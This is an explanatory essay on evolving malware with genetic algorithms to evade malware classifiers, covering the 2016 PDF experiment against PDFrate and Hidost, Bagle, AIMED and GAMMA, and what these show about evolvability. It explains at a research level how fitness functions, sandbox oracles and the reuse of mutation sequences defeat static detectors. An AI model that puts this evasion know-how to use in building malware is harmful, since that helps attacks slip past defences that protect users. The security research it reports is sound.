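# Evolving malware against classifiers in the laboratory, and what it shows about evolvability

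## Evolutionary search, malware classifiers and evolvability

Evolutionary search methods, such as genetic algorithms and genetic programming, make random changes to copies of an object, keep the copies that score best on a chosen measure, and repeat. Since 2009 security researchers have applied them to malware, software built to do harm. They start from a working malicious file, alter copies of it at random, and keep the copies that a detector rates as less suspicious, while a separate test checks that the harmful behaviour is still there. The usual aim is to find out how easily the detector fails, but the experiments also bear on the older question of whether ordinary software can evolve or whether random change simply breaks it. A file that changes over many rounds, keeps working and ends with a property it lacked at the start looks like a case of adaptation. The strength of that case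 depends on the starting program, the kinds of change, the score and the test, all of which the researchers supply.

### From a file to a score

The detectors are mostly classifiers, programs that label a file malicious or benign, usually after training on examples. Many are static, meaning they work without running the file. Running a suspicious file takes time and a carefully isolated machine, as *Trident* (2026) points out in its survey of the field, but an attacker can manipulate static evidence more easily.

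A classifier needs numbers, so software first reduces the file to a fixed list of them, its features. Typical features are the size of the file, how often each byte value occurs, counts of certain text strings, and fields from the header. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, released feature lists and labels for more than 3.2 million files, and a Windows program in that collection becomes a list of 2,568 numbers. In the notation of *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), which uses an earlier list of 2,381 numbers, feature extraction is a function φ that takes a file x to a point φ(x) in a space with one dimension per feature. Training then finds a second function, f, that turns the point into a score:

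s(x) = f(φ(x))

The score is often a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels a file malicious when the score reaches a threshold t, say 0.5. Training adjusts f until it makes few mistakes on files with known labels.

Classifiers built this way do very well on test data. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), which reports an experiment on malicious PDF files, cites accuracies from earlier work of 99.58% for a Windows classifier and over 99.9% for a PDF classifier. These accuracies were measured on test files that resemble the training files, and they carry over to new files only if those come from the same distribution. Someone who changes a file in response to the classifier's output breaks that assumption.

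A further weakness is that a classifier can learn any feature that separates the malicious examples from the benign ones, whether or not that feature has anything to do with harm. Suppose a program learns to tell repair manuals from novels, and every manual in the training set is printed on large paper. Using paper size alone, the program will be nearly perfect on other books from the same shelves, but it will misclassify a manual reprinted as a small paperback, even though the text is the same. Malicious files in a collection likewise differ from benign ones in many ways that the harm does not require, and Xu and colleagues suspected that classifiers were relying on those differences.

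Better test sets help up to a point. Joyce and colleagues put the first 52 weeks of their files into the training set and the next 12 into the test set, so that the test reflects how malware changes over time. They also added a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. Both sets are closer to working conditions than a random split, but neither contains files that someone altered to evade the classifier under test, using its scores as feedback. Accuracy on a fixed set is an average over existing files, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect the new files that an evolutionary search produces.

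### One cycle of the search

The search begins with a seed, a working file that the classifier correctly labels as malicious. In Xu and colleagues' general design, the experimenter needs only a rough idea of the features the classifier is likely to use and a way to submit files and get scores back.

A program copies the seed many times and makes random changes to each copy to produce variants. The classifier scores each variant, and a test called the oracle checks whether the variant still does what the seed did. For malware, the oracle usually runs the variant in an isolated machine and compares its behaviour with a record of the seed's. This is slow, but easier than detecting malware in general, because the oracle has to recognise only one behaviour that the experimenter has already observed.

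A fitness function then combines the two results into a single number for ranking the variants:

- fitness(x) = t − s(x), if the oracle finds that x has kept the function;
- fitness(x) = the lowest possible value, if it has not.

A positive value means that the variant's score is below the threshold and its function is intact, so the search has found an evasive variant. If there is none, the program selects high-ranking variants as parents for the next round and replaces the broken ones with copies of the seed or of earlier good variants. It replaces them because further random change is very unlikely to restore a lost function, so a population made up entirely of broken variants has little chance of producing an evasive one. The cycle repeats until an evasive variant appears or the rounds run out.

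The oracle either passes or rejects a variant, while the score is graded. A variant at 0.7 therefore outranks one at 0.9 even though the classifier still flags both, which allows several small gains to add up to a large one.

### An eight-bit example

An eight-bit string can illustrate the whole procedure. The seed is 10111111. Its first three bits are its "function", and the oracle checks only that they stay 101. The toy detector's score is the share of ones in the last five bits, and a string passes if its score is below 0.5. In the seed, all five of these bits are ones, so its score is 1.0 and its fitness is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. A passing string can have at most two ones in those five places, so at least three of the seed's ones must become zeros.

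On each try the search program flips one of the eight bits at random and keeps the result only if its fitness is higher than before. One possible run goes like this:

| Try | Bit flipped | Result | Function kept? | Score | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6th | 10111011 | yes | 0.8 | −0.3 | kept |
| 2 | 2nd | 11111011 | no | 0.8 | lowest | discarded |
| 3 | 4th | 10101011 | yes | 0.6 | −0.1 | kept |
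| 4 | 6th | 10101111 | yes | 0.8 | −0.3 | discarded |
| 5 | 1st | 00101011 | no | 0.6 | lowest | discarded |
| 6 | 8th | 10101010 | yes | 0.4 | +0.1 | kept; passes |

Six tries is about average. When each try succeeds with probability p, the mean number of tries until the first success is 1/p. At the start five of the eight flips are useful, then four, then three, so the expected total is

8/5 + 8/4 + 8/3 ≈ 6.3.

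Drawing whole strings at random would take 16 tries on average, compared with six for the search from a working seed. One string in eight begins with 101, and half of those have two ones or fewer in the remaining places, so one draw in sixteen succeeds. This small gap widens fast as the function gets longer. If the function took up 30 bits instead of three, with the same five bits for the detector to score, random drawing would need about two billion tries on average, and the search from a working seed would need about 27. Nearly all of the difference comes from the seed, because the experimenter supplied the function at the start and the search never had to find it.

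The toy is easier than the real problem in one respect. Its function and its appearance sit in separate bits, so a flip that breaks the function never improves the score, and the rule of keeping only improvements would reject it even without an oracle. Real files don't separate the two so cleanly. If the detector instead counts ones across all eight bits, the two ones in 101 add to the score like any others, and four of the string's seven ones must become zeros for it to pass. A search that looked only at the score would pick those four at random, and in six runs out of seven it would change at least one of the two ones that the function needs, producing a string that passes the detector but no longer works.

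### The conditions of Darwinian evolution

Biologists often reduce Darwin's theory to a short list of conditions. The best-known version, from Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), is that individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), a theoretical paper on malware, counts replication as a separate condition. Its list of replication, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success is more convenient for software. None of these conditions is specific to cells or genes, and Lewontin concluded that any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits may evolve.

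The bit string meets very little of this on its own. It does not replicate, since the search program makes every copy. It comes closer to having heritable variation, because strings can differ and a zero in the sixth place is still there after copying, but the program makes the flips that create the differences. Reproductive success depends on the experimenter, who put a minus sign in front of the score so that a string scoring 0.6 leaves descendants and one scoring 0.8 does not. Without the minus sign, the same procedure would select for strings that look as suspicious as possible.

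The toy still counts as a case of selection. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) compares the standard lists of those conditions. He notes that they don't distinguish natural from artificial selection, and he sees no theoretical need for the distinction within biology. He is stricter about reproduction. If some members of a population die off faster than others and none reproduce, the mix of types changes, but this is culling, which is only a part of evolution by natural selection. Making a hundred variants at once and picking the least suspicious would be similar. The search goes further because each string it keeps becomes the parent of the next, so the third useful flip is added to a string that already has the first two.

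Cases vary a good deal in how much of the process someone controls. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules copied themselves in a flask. The researchers supplied the copying enzyme, the raw materials and, in one experiment, a substance that interferes with copying. With that substance present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0; without it, both took one minute. The researchers chose the conditions, but nobody ranked the molecules, and the faster copier became more common by copying faster. Tierra, a simulated world that Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, is further still from selective breeding. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

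In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses this difference to separate breeding from blind evolution. Both satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions, but in breeding humans set the criteria and control who reproduces. Boudry classes genetic algorithms as breeding and Tierra as blind evolution, following a distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" settings that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew in a 2026 paper on AI systems that might evolve. By that standard the malware experiments are breeding. Boudry and the three researchers disagree about how close AI is to the ecosystem setting and how far breeding can be trusted. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that a breeder judges complex systems only by their observed behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to rule out. An oracle has the same limitation, since it checks only what the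 variant did while under test.

### Evolvability and neutral change

A process can satisfy all three conditions and still get nowhere if none of the random changes is ever an improvement. Such a process lacks evolvability, a term with several definitions. Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, defined it as a population's ability "to produce variants fitter than any yet existing". Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, a review of the biological research, define it as the ability to produce and maintain heritable variation, and stress that it is a disposition, which a system has even when it isn't using it. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, compare it to solubility, since sugar is soluble even while still in the packet. Similarly, a population of identical seeds contains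 no variation but may have a great capacity to vary. For judging the malware experiments, it is most useful to combine these ideas and define evolvability as a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can build into new adaptations.

In the toy, Altenberg's version of evolvability can be measured as the chance that a single flip gives a fitter string. This chance is 5/8 for the seed, then 4/8, then 3/8. If the search continued past the threshold, the chance would keep falling and reach zero at 10100000, since no string can score lower. This kind of evolvability therefore depends closely on the fitness function. The toy also shows why the words "new adaptations" matter, since the search has changed the string's appearance without giving it any new ability.

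Iliopoulos and colleagues emphasized this difference between variation in appearance, where a program looks different but does the same things, and variation in function, where it does something else. They held that malware which varies only in appearance can never show differences in reproductive success, which seems too strong. The claim is right for a defence that responds to behaviour, because it would catch every variant alike. But when a detector scores appearance, a variant's appearance decides whether it survives.

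Evolvability also depends on the representation, the form in which the search stores and changes a program. Wagner and Altenberg illustrate this with two attempts to evolve computer programs. In 1959 Friedberg mutated program code and selected the best results, but the mutations in effect randomised what the programs did, and no adaptation followed. In 1992 Koza also used selection, but he stored programs as trees of nested expressions and recombined their branches, and the resulting programs performed well on complex tasks. The toy would have Friedberg's problem if its representation made any change scramble all eight bits. Each try would then be a fresh random draw, and the average would go from 6.3 back to sixteen.

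Biologists cannot easily swap one genetic system for another and compare the results. Wagner and Altenberg observe that in evolutionary computing, "the programmer controls the genetic system". This makes it a good place to study evolvability, but it also makes success harder to interpret, because much of that success may be due to the choice of representation. This contribution is easy to overlook because, as Van Belle and Ackley point out, a typical genetic algorithm defines selection explicitly in the fitness function, while the sources of evolvability are scattered through the representation and the permitted changes.

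Tolerance for random change may help programs evolve. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2018) call a random change to a program neutral if the program still passes its tests, and define mutational robustness as the fraction of random changes that are neutral. They give the example of a sorting routine that splits a list in two and sorts each part. Swapping the order of the two sorting steps changes how the program runs, but it still returns the same sorted list. Over 30% of random changes were neutral in the programs they measured, compared with five in eight for the toy seed.

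"Neutral" has a narrower meaning here than in biology, where a neutral mutation is one that has no effect on fitness. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most of the mutations that accumulate in populations might be neutral in that sense. In the malware searches, a change is neutral if it doesn't affect the tested behaviour, though it can still alter the score a great deal. Selection on appearance acts only on changes that are neutral in this second sense.

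Schulte and colleagues use an idea from biology to explain how neutral change could help evolution. A population can drift through a neutral space, a connected set of forms that all work, and so come within one mutation of new forms that were out of reach from where it began. They add that in models, robustness can help or hinder evolution, depending on population size, mutation rate and how fitness varies between forms. The toy example also has a neutral space, the 32 strings that begin with 101, and a series of single flips can turn any of them into any other without leaving the space. But this drift brings nothing useful within reach, because every flip that leaves the space changes one of the first three bits, and the oracle rejects the result as broken. It would reject strings beginning with 111 or 001 even if they happened to be good for something else.

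## The 2016 experiment on malicious PDF files

In February 2016 Xu and colleagues presented an experiment that applied this kind of search to real malware. They started from 500 malicious PDF files, called seeds, and tested variants against two published classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost. For each classifier, the search found an evasive variant of every seed. Other groups have since reused the seeds and the method. Several design choices helped the search succeed: how the program stored a file, which files it started from, what it did with broken variants, and how it passed successful changes from one seed to the next. The result may therefore overstate how easily working malicious files adapt.

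### A document as a tree of objects

A PDF file is mostly a collection of objects. An object may be a number, a piece of text, a list, or a longer block of data such as an image or a script. Objects can refer to one another. In a short report, a root object might point to a list of pages, the list to each page, and each page to its own text and pictures. A diagram of these references looks like a tree, but Šrndić and Laskov (2013) point out in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* that it can also contain loops, since a page can refer back to the list it belongs to. The rest of the file is largely bookkeeping, including an index of where each object starts.

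Trees of this kind suit evolutionary search for much the same reason that Koza's did. To remove one picture from page 3 of the report, a program deletes one branch of the tree, writes the remaining objects to a new file and builds a new index. The result is an ordinary document with one picture fewer. If the program instead deleted the same number of bytes at a random position in the file, it could cut an object in half and leave the index pointing to the wrong places, and the file might not open.

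Xu and colleagues used an open-source library to turn each file into a tree and back. The program chose at random whether to delete an object, insert a new one or replace one object with another. New material came from ordinary benign documents, so each part added to a variant was complete and already had a place in a working file. The designers thus supplied a generous source of variation.

The trees in this experiment are made of document parts, unlike Koza's, which were programs. A malicious PDF typically contains a script or other object that exploits a flaw in the reading software to run the attacker's code. The search could remove or replace such an object, but it could not rewrite the instructions inside. Xu and colleagues worked at this level because both classifiers measured the structure of objects. They note that they would have had to alter the scripts if a classifier had examined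 them.

### PDFrate and Hidost

Smutz and Stavrou (2012) introduced PDFrate in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features*. PDFrate reduces a document to 202 features, which describe its metadata (such as the author field) and the number, size and position of its parts. A thousand decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, then classify the file. The score is the share of trees that classify it as malicious, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Smutz and Stavrou reported detection rates above 99%, and that a version trained to depend less on its strongest features remained effective against an attacker who knew those features. Xu and colleagues ran their search against a public reimplementation that uses the 135 documented features and performs almost identically.

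Hidost, built by Šrndić and Laskov, uses only the shape of the tree. For each of 6,087 routes from the root to an object, it records a 1 if the document contains that route and a 0 if it doesn't. Training finds a boundary between malicious and benign files, and a file's score is its distance from that boundary, positive on the malicious side. Šrndić and Laskov designed Hidost partly to resist evasion. They argued that an attacker could not easily remove the telltale parts of a file without risking breaking the attack, and that adding harmless parts would often fail to help. Under the toughest attack they could think of, the number of malicious files that Hidost missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

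Xu and colleagues set out to remove two limits of that attack. It only added features, and it changed the lists of numbers that represent the files without building actual documents. An evolutionary search that produces real files and tests each one avoids both limits.

### How 10,980 files became 500 seeds

The oracle was a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that opened each document in a PDF reader and recorded what happened. The seeds were files that try to download more malware after taking control of the reader. The sandbox had no internet connection, so a simulator responded to the requests, and the oracle compared the hosts and web addresses each variant requested with those its seed had requested. If they matched, the oracle counted the variant as having kept its seed's function. This test influenced the choice of seeds more than any other factor.

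| Stage of selection | Files |
|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs in the archive | 10,980 |
| Static analysis found calls to the network | 9,688 |
| The sandbox observed network activity | 1,414 |
| Still worked after conversion to a tree and back, without duplicates | 1,384 |
| Of these, PDFrate flagged | 1,378 |
| Of these, Hidost flagged | 502 |
| Both classifiers flagged | 500 |

Most of the loss occurred because the sandbox did not reproduce behaviour that static analysis had predicted. Xu and colleagues attribute this to imperfect network simulation and to malware that may detect a sandbox and not show its malicious behaviour there. They argue that the loss does not affect an attacker's chances, because someone who writes malware can build a test for its particular behaviour. That seems right as a point about security, but the 500 seeds are a rather uniform sample of software. All of them exploit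 one of two known flaws in the same PDF reader, with 333 files using one flaw and 167 the other, and all show the same general kind of behaviour. They also all survived conversion to a tree and back, although this step broke only 11 files.

The last rows of the table show that Hidost flagged only 502 of 1,384 working malicious files, or 36%, although it had missed just 28 of 5,000 in its designers' own test. Its training files came from a different collection, so this may show how poorly a classifier's accuracy can carry over to files from another source, even when nobody has altered them to evade it. PDFrate's training set, by contrast, included 5,000 malicious files from the archive that supplied the seeds, so it had probably been trained on many of the seeds themselves.

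Xu and colleagues also measured how repeatable the oracle was. They ran every seed ten times and compared several kinds of record. The one they chose captured some behaviour in all 500 seeds, and on average a seed gave its most common result in 95% of runs. The least consistent seed did so in only half of its runs. An oracle that compares records will therefore sometimes reject a variant that still works. That wastes time but can't create a false success, whereas accepting a variant that no longer works does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, could still detect the behaviour of 495 of the 500 seeds in their own sandbox.

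Xu and colleagues tried a simpler oracle, an analysis service that recognises malicious content without confirming that it runs in a real reader, but it turned out to be useless. It passed many variants that looked evasive but would not have worked, because random changes often left the harmful content in place while preventing it from running. The files easily lost their function, even with a representation that kept every variant well formed.

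### Small populations and a safety net

Each run kept a population of 48 variants for at most 20 generations, so it could examine at most 960 variants, a small number for an evolutionary search. Xu and colleagues chose these limits mainly so that the experiment would finish in reasonable time, and did not tune them for success. Many genetic algorithms also recombine parts of two parents, but they used only mutation, which was enough here. The inserted material came from three benign documents, which they picked from 179 because the classifiers rated them the least suspicious.

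The program replaced each broken variant with one of three files, chosen at random with equal probability: the original seed, the best variant found so far, or the best variant of the previous generation. If half of all altered copies stopped working in each generation, for example, a single line of descent would have about one chance in a million of lasting 20 generations. A natural population is more likely to last because the survivors' offspring replace the lost members, but it can still die out if one generation leaves no survivors. The PDF populations could not die out, because the program stored unaltered copies of the seed and the best variant and could restart from them at any time. Broken variants used sandbox time but did not erase the search's earlier progress. A success rate of 100% is therefore compatible with a high rate of breakage, and does not show that the files were robust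 to mutation.

Refilling a population from a few selected variants makes its members close relatives, and the search can then get stuck on one approach, a problem known as premature convergence. When Chen and colleagues adapted the method for a study of more robust detectors, they kept the population of 48 and the limit of 20 generations but drew replacement variants from a wider range of earlier ones, partly at random. They also found that the original insertions and replacements generated many different files but fewer differences that their classifier could detect. Selection could not act on much of the variation, because two quite different documents could get exactly the same score.

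### What the search found

Against PDFrate, the search took just under six days and produced 16,985 evasive variants, an average of 34 per seed. Against Hidost, it took about two days and produced 2,859, an average of 5.7 per seed. According to Xu and colleagues' conference slides, PDFrate was 99.76% accurate on test data and Hidost 99.96%, but each classifier had a miss rate of 100% under attack, meaning that every one of the 500 malicious seeds had at least one variant that evaded it.

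The experiment ran on one desktop computer, and the oracle took up more than nine-tenths of the running time. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017), which used the same seeds, reports that one sandbox test took about 45 seconds. Xu and colleagues could test about 1,000 variants an hour by running 16 virtual machines in parallel.

That rate suggests, roughly, that the typical search was short. The six days spent on PDFrate allowed at most 144,000 tests, or fewer than 300 per seed. The two days spent on Hidost allowed about 48,000, or fewer than 100 per seed, which is about two generations of 48 variants. These are averages, and some seeds needed far more tests than others. The limit of 960 applied to a single run, and seeds that failed were run again. It took two rounds against Hidost and four against PDFrate to find an evasive variant for every seed.

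A single change was enough to get 162 of the 500 seeds past PDFrate. This hardly deserves to be called evolution, because nothing had to build up over generations. A program that made a batch of single changes and picked out the copies that passed would also have succeeded with these seeds, and Godfrey-Smith would call that culling. Fifteen fairly short sequences of changes, none longer than 45 steps, were enough for 400 of the seeds.

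The remaining hundred are better evidence of cumulative change. They needed sequences of between 48 and 354 steps, and most had further to go because they started with scores very close to 1. But the number of steps overstates the amount of adaptation. Xu and colleagues found that the longest sequence that worked against Hidost had 85 steps but altered only 23 of the features that the classifier measures. A sequence of 23 steps, or perhaps fewer, would have worked as well. The extra changes survived because they did no harm and happened to be in the same file as useful ones. Biologists call this hitchhiking, where a neutral mutation spreads because it is linked to a favourable one.

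The two classifiers also differed in how difficulty was spread over the seeds. Against PDFrate, a few changes worked on a large group of seeds, and the rest were much harder. Against Hidost, single changes worked on only one or two seeds each, and the difficulty rose more evenly. Longer sequences of changes tended to work on more seeds, and one of 61 steps worked on 334. Yet the search defeated Hidost three times faster than PDFrate, even though Hidost's designers had aimed to make it resist evasion. Xu and colleagues think this is because mutations affect Hidost's score more directly. Removing an object from the tree switches off Hidost's features for that object and everything below it, but shifts many of PDFrate's counts and positions at once. Changes therefore interfere with one another more in PDFrate, so the search may need more of them to cross the threshold.

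The experiment shows how evolvability depends on the rest of the set-up. Both halves used the same seeds, mutations and oracle. Only the classifier, the fitness function built on it and the benign files used as raw material differed, and these differences changed both the speed of the search and the kind of solution it found.

### One discovery, many successes

When a run succeeded, the program stored the sequence of changes that had worked, and when a run failed, it stored the sequence that had produced the fittest variant. It then replayed the stored sequences on later seeds to create part of their first generation, so the search on a later seed could start with all or most of a solution found on an earlier one.

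The bit string from the previous section shows how much this can help. If 500 strings all begin with 101 and end in five ones, a search on the first string needs about six tries to find three useful flips. Making the same three flips in the other 499 then gets them all past the detector immediately. The table of results would list 500 successes, but they would come from only one search, and they would mainly show that the strings were alike and that the detector had the same weakness for each of them.

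The PDF experiment lies somewhere between this and 500 independent trials. Against PDFrate, 72 sequences of changes accounted for the successes on all 500 seeds. One sequence consisted of a single change and worked on 155 seeds, while another had 189 steps and worked on two. Later sequences tended to be longer, in part because the program extended old ones that had not quite succeeded on a new seed. This is how a sequence could reach 354 steps when each run had only 20 generations. Xu and colleagues warn that the time spent on any one seed means little, since it depends on which seeds came before, and the same caution applies to the number of successes. Dang and colleagues note that the method exploits a regularity across files, because steps that work for one malicious sample are likely to work for others. Their own method also reached 100% success, without using this regularity or the classifier's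 scores.

*Poster* describes an earlier pilot by Xu, Qi and Evans, with 50 seeds, populations of 48 and a limit of ten generations, and mentions no reuse of earlier solutions. The search evaded both classifiers for all 50 seeds, in about 16 hours for PDFrate and 14 for Hidost. That is roughly 19 and 17 minutes per seed, compared with averages of 16 and 5 minutes in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because the settings and the sandbox differed, but it suggests that reuse saved much more time against Hidost than against PDFrate. Since the pilot apparently didn't share solutions between seeds, its 50 runs may be better evidence than the main experiment's 500 of whether a search can succeed from a single seed.

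Reuse has no close parallel among the Darwinian conditions. Offspring inherited changes from their parents, as the conditions require, but seeds also received changes from unrelated files through a store the experimenters maintained. Bacteria similarly pick up genes from other bacteria, but without a maintained store of genes that have worked.

### Passing one classifier and failing the other

Xu and colleagues then gave each classifier the variants that had evolved against the other. For 388 of the 500 seeds, variants found against Hidost also passed PDFrate. In the other direction, variants found against PDFrate passed Hidost for only two seeds. (The conference slides give 387 for the first of these figures, a difference too small to matter.)

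The asymmetry follows from what the classifiers measure. To get past Hidost, a search has to change which parts the tree contains, and this also alters many of the counts and sizes that PDFrate uses. A search against PDFrate can change those counts greatly while barely affecting which of Hidost's routes are present. Breeders also find that selecting for one trait often changes another that depends on the same underlying differences, and that the strength of this side effect can vary with the direction of selection.

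For more than three-quarters of the seeds, the search against Hidost produced files that also passed PDFrate, even though the search never used PDFrate's score and so didn't select variants for that ability. The search against PDFrate produced files that also passed Hidost for only two seeds, which shows how local the adaptation was. Its variants generally looked harmless only by PDFrate's measure, and Hidost still flagged nearly all of them.

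It is unclear how far the cross-evasion result extends. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) objects that it rests on a small number of classifiers that may have overfitted, or learned quirks of their training files, and questions whether the method would do as well on Windows programs. It also says the search takes a lot of computation. The search succeeded every few minutes on a desktop, and sixteen minutes is a short time for someone who needs one evasive file, but a long time for someone who wants to generate large numbers of variants for a study.

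### Superficial features

Xu and colleagues thought the results confirmed that the classifiers relied on differences between malicious and ordinary files that were unrelated to the harm. People who write malicious PDFs tend to include little beyond what the attack needs, while ordinary documents contain much that word processors and publishing software add automatically. A classifier trained on both will learn to treat a bare file as suspicious. This works well until someone adds ordinary parts to a malicious file, which changes its appearance without changing the attack.

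The researchers compared one seed, which PDFrate scored at 0.998, with a variant that scored 0.43 after a simple change. For each feature that differed between the two, they gave the seed the variant's value for that feature alone and measured how far the score dropped. Then they did the reverse, restoring the seed's value in the variant and measuring how far the score rose. One feature's combined effect in the two tests was nearly three times that of any other, though it had no part in the attack. It affected the score because most malicious files in the training set lacked something that almost every benign document has. Across the whole experiment, the evasive variants altered 68 of PDFrate's 135 features but fewer than 50 of Hidost's 6,087.

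The designers of both classifiers deliberately chose such indirect signs. Smutz and Stavrou held that anything closely associated with malicious activity could help detection, even if it was not itself malicious. Šrndić and Laskov said their method looked for "side-effects" of malicious content in a document's structure. This approach is sensible for files whose authors are not reacting to the detector, and it avoids the difficult analysis of hidden scripts. The evolutionary search succeeded by changing these side effects while preserving the malicious behaviour.

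Xu and colleagues considered overfitting as an explanation for the classifiers' failure, but doubted that standard remedies such as more training data would be enough, because no one can collect a complete set of future malware and none of the remedies accounts for an opponent who searches for weaknesses. Later work gives them some support. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) finds that research on PDF malware still builds mainly on the features of PDFrate and Hidost, and that attempts to harden classifiers through better training have not resolved the weakness of those features.

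If a blind search with untuned settings finds evasive variants, the classifier is not robust. Xu and colleagues don't treat a failed search as proof of safety, because a better search or a skilled person might still find a variant. They suggest hiding the classifier's scores as a partial defence, but they mainly recommend using features that an attacker can't change without disrupting the attack. In the bit-string example, the ideal detector of this type would flag every string that begins with 101 and ignore the other five bits. Any string that passed would have lost its function, so no search could produce an evasive variant, however many changes a string could undergo and still function.

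## Experiments on executables, web pages and phone apps

Program files break more easily than PDF documents, since one misplaced change can stop them from running. Some researchers who applied the method to programs limited the search to changes that were unlikely to do damage, some ran the variants to see which still worked, and some did neither. A high success rate can therefore come from a well-chosen set of changes or from a test that misses broken files.

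### The Bagle worm as a form with 14 boxes

The earliest of these experiments came seven years before the PDF one. In *Evolvable Malware*, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) worked with Bagle, a worm that spread by emailing copies of itself. They wanted its function to vary because, in their view, a virus that rewrites its own code but keeps doing the same things does not truly evolve.

They compared 15 known variants of Bagle and found that these differed mainly in a few details, such as the date on which the worm stops working. They therefore described each variant by 14 attributes and built a library of the values that each attribute could take. Any combination of these values gave a complete description. They drew the first population at random from the library. A genetic algorithm then recombined the descriptions and occasionally changed a value, and a code generator turned the results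 back into program files.

The fitness function made no use of a detector. It measured resemblance to known variants of Bagle. If fᵢ is the closeness of the match on attribute i, a list of k attributes has the fitness

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k

and an exact copy of a known variant scores 1. Some of the variants played no part in this score, and the researchers counted a match with one of these as a success. After 500 generations, average resemblance to the variants that guided the search was between 0.79 and 0.96, depending on the variant and the settings. For the held-out variants it was between 0.42 and 0.61. It is hard to know what to make of the lower range without a figure for how closely the known variants resemble one another. In the largest populations about half the offspring counted as matches with held-out variants, though whether that makes them new depends on what the library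 already contained.

Noreen and colleagues also gave a sample of the evolved files to two antivirus products. AVG recognised 98.98% of them. Symantec missed 58.9%, labelled 26.64% as Bagle and labelled the other 14.46% as a different virus. The researchers treated both recognition and non-recognition as support, because a recognised file was a real Bagle and a missed one might be an unknown variant, so hardly any result could have counted against them. They acknowledged that only running an unrecognised file would show whether it was malware, but they did not do this.

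In a second study, *Using Formal Grammar and Genetic Operators to Evolve Malware*, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) evolved code rather than settings. They chose COM infectors, simple viruses that attach themselves to an old type of program file, and wrote a formal grammar for them, a set of rules for which pieces of code may follow which. The search recombined the rules, and a generator wrote source code from them. A "significant proportion" of the evolved population were valid viruses, so even a grammar written for one simple kind of virus did not guarantee a valid program. About 7% of the evolved malware escaped commercial antivirus software. A broken virus can also escape detection, so the 7% is evidence of adaptation only if those programs worked.

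### A plan for web pages

The PDF experiment soon prompted Kharkar to propose a similar one on malicious web pages, in *Evading Web Malware Classifiers using Genetic Programming*. He would extract the scripts from a page, turn each into a tree, and insert, delete, replace or recombine branches, taking new material from benign pages. An isolated machine would serve as the oracle, checking whether each altered page kept the original's essential behaviour.

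The design looks almost the same as Xu and colleagues', but the branches of a script's tree are pieces of code, so a random change can alter the malicious instructions. Kharkar therefore expected many variants to be corrupt.

The classifiers were a further obstacle because, unlike PDFrate and Hidost, modern web classifiers also look at what a page does when it runs. To get past one, a variant may have to behave differently while keeping the behaviour that makes it malicious. Kharkar predicted that the random search used on PDFs would fail here, and proposed combining random changes with hand-written rules specific to the scripting language. The project was at an early stage and had no results, so it is evidence only that a researcher who knew the PDF method well did not expect it to work on web pages without such rules.

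### Windows programs, with and without a sandbox

AIMED, a system Castro and colleagues introduced in 2019, followed the PDF design most closely. It applied genetic programming to Windows malware that a classifier already detected, and ran the variants in a sandbox each round to check that they still worked. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) reports that AIMED found evasive files in up to 50% less time than random changes did. That saving is useful, but it implies that random changes also produced evasive files eventually. In 82% of cases, AIMED's files also evaded detectors other than the one that guided the search.

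Sandbox runs are slow, and Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, designed a method called GAMMA to do without them. GAMMA only adds content, copied from benign programs, which the altered program never executes. The harmful behaviour should therefore survive by construction, and no oracle is needed. A variant is a list s of 75 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each available piece of benign content, giving the fraction of that piece to add. The search looks for the list with the lowest value of

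F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s)

where x ⊕ s is the malicious program with the additions, f is the classifier's score, C(s) is the amount of material added and λ is the price of adding it. With a low price, the search finds files that look very harmless but are much larger than the original. With a high price, the files stay smaller and the classifier catches more of them.

Demetrio and colleagues tested GAMMA with 500 malicious programs against two classifiers, one built from decision trees and the other a neural network called MalConv that reads a file's raw bytes. On a larger collection of unaltered malware, the trees had detected 95% of files and the network 69%. In the most successful setting, detection fell to 14% for the trees and 4% for the network. Adding random bytes instead of benign content barely lowered detection, so evasion depended on the content added.

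Another of their tests suggests that the task required little evolution. The researchers withheld the score and gave the search only the verdict, malicious or benign. Every detected variant therefore had the same infinitely bad fitness, and selection could not act on differences between them. Yet with a limit of 30 queries, or about three rounds of a population of ten, detection fell to 31% for the trees and 4% for the network. Most of the successes must have come from early random draws on a good stock of benign material. The later rounds mostly made the additions smaller.

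The evolved files also evaded some commercial antivirus engines. For 200 malicious programs, an average of 46.6 out of 70 engines detected the original, 40.8 detected it after random bytes were added, and 34.5 detected the version that GAMMA had evolved against the decision trees. Random padding alone reduced detections by nearly half as much as GAMMA did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the amount of padding was fixed while the evolved additions could be larger.

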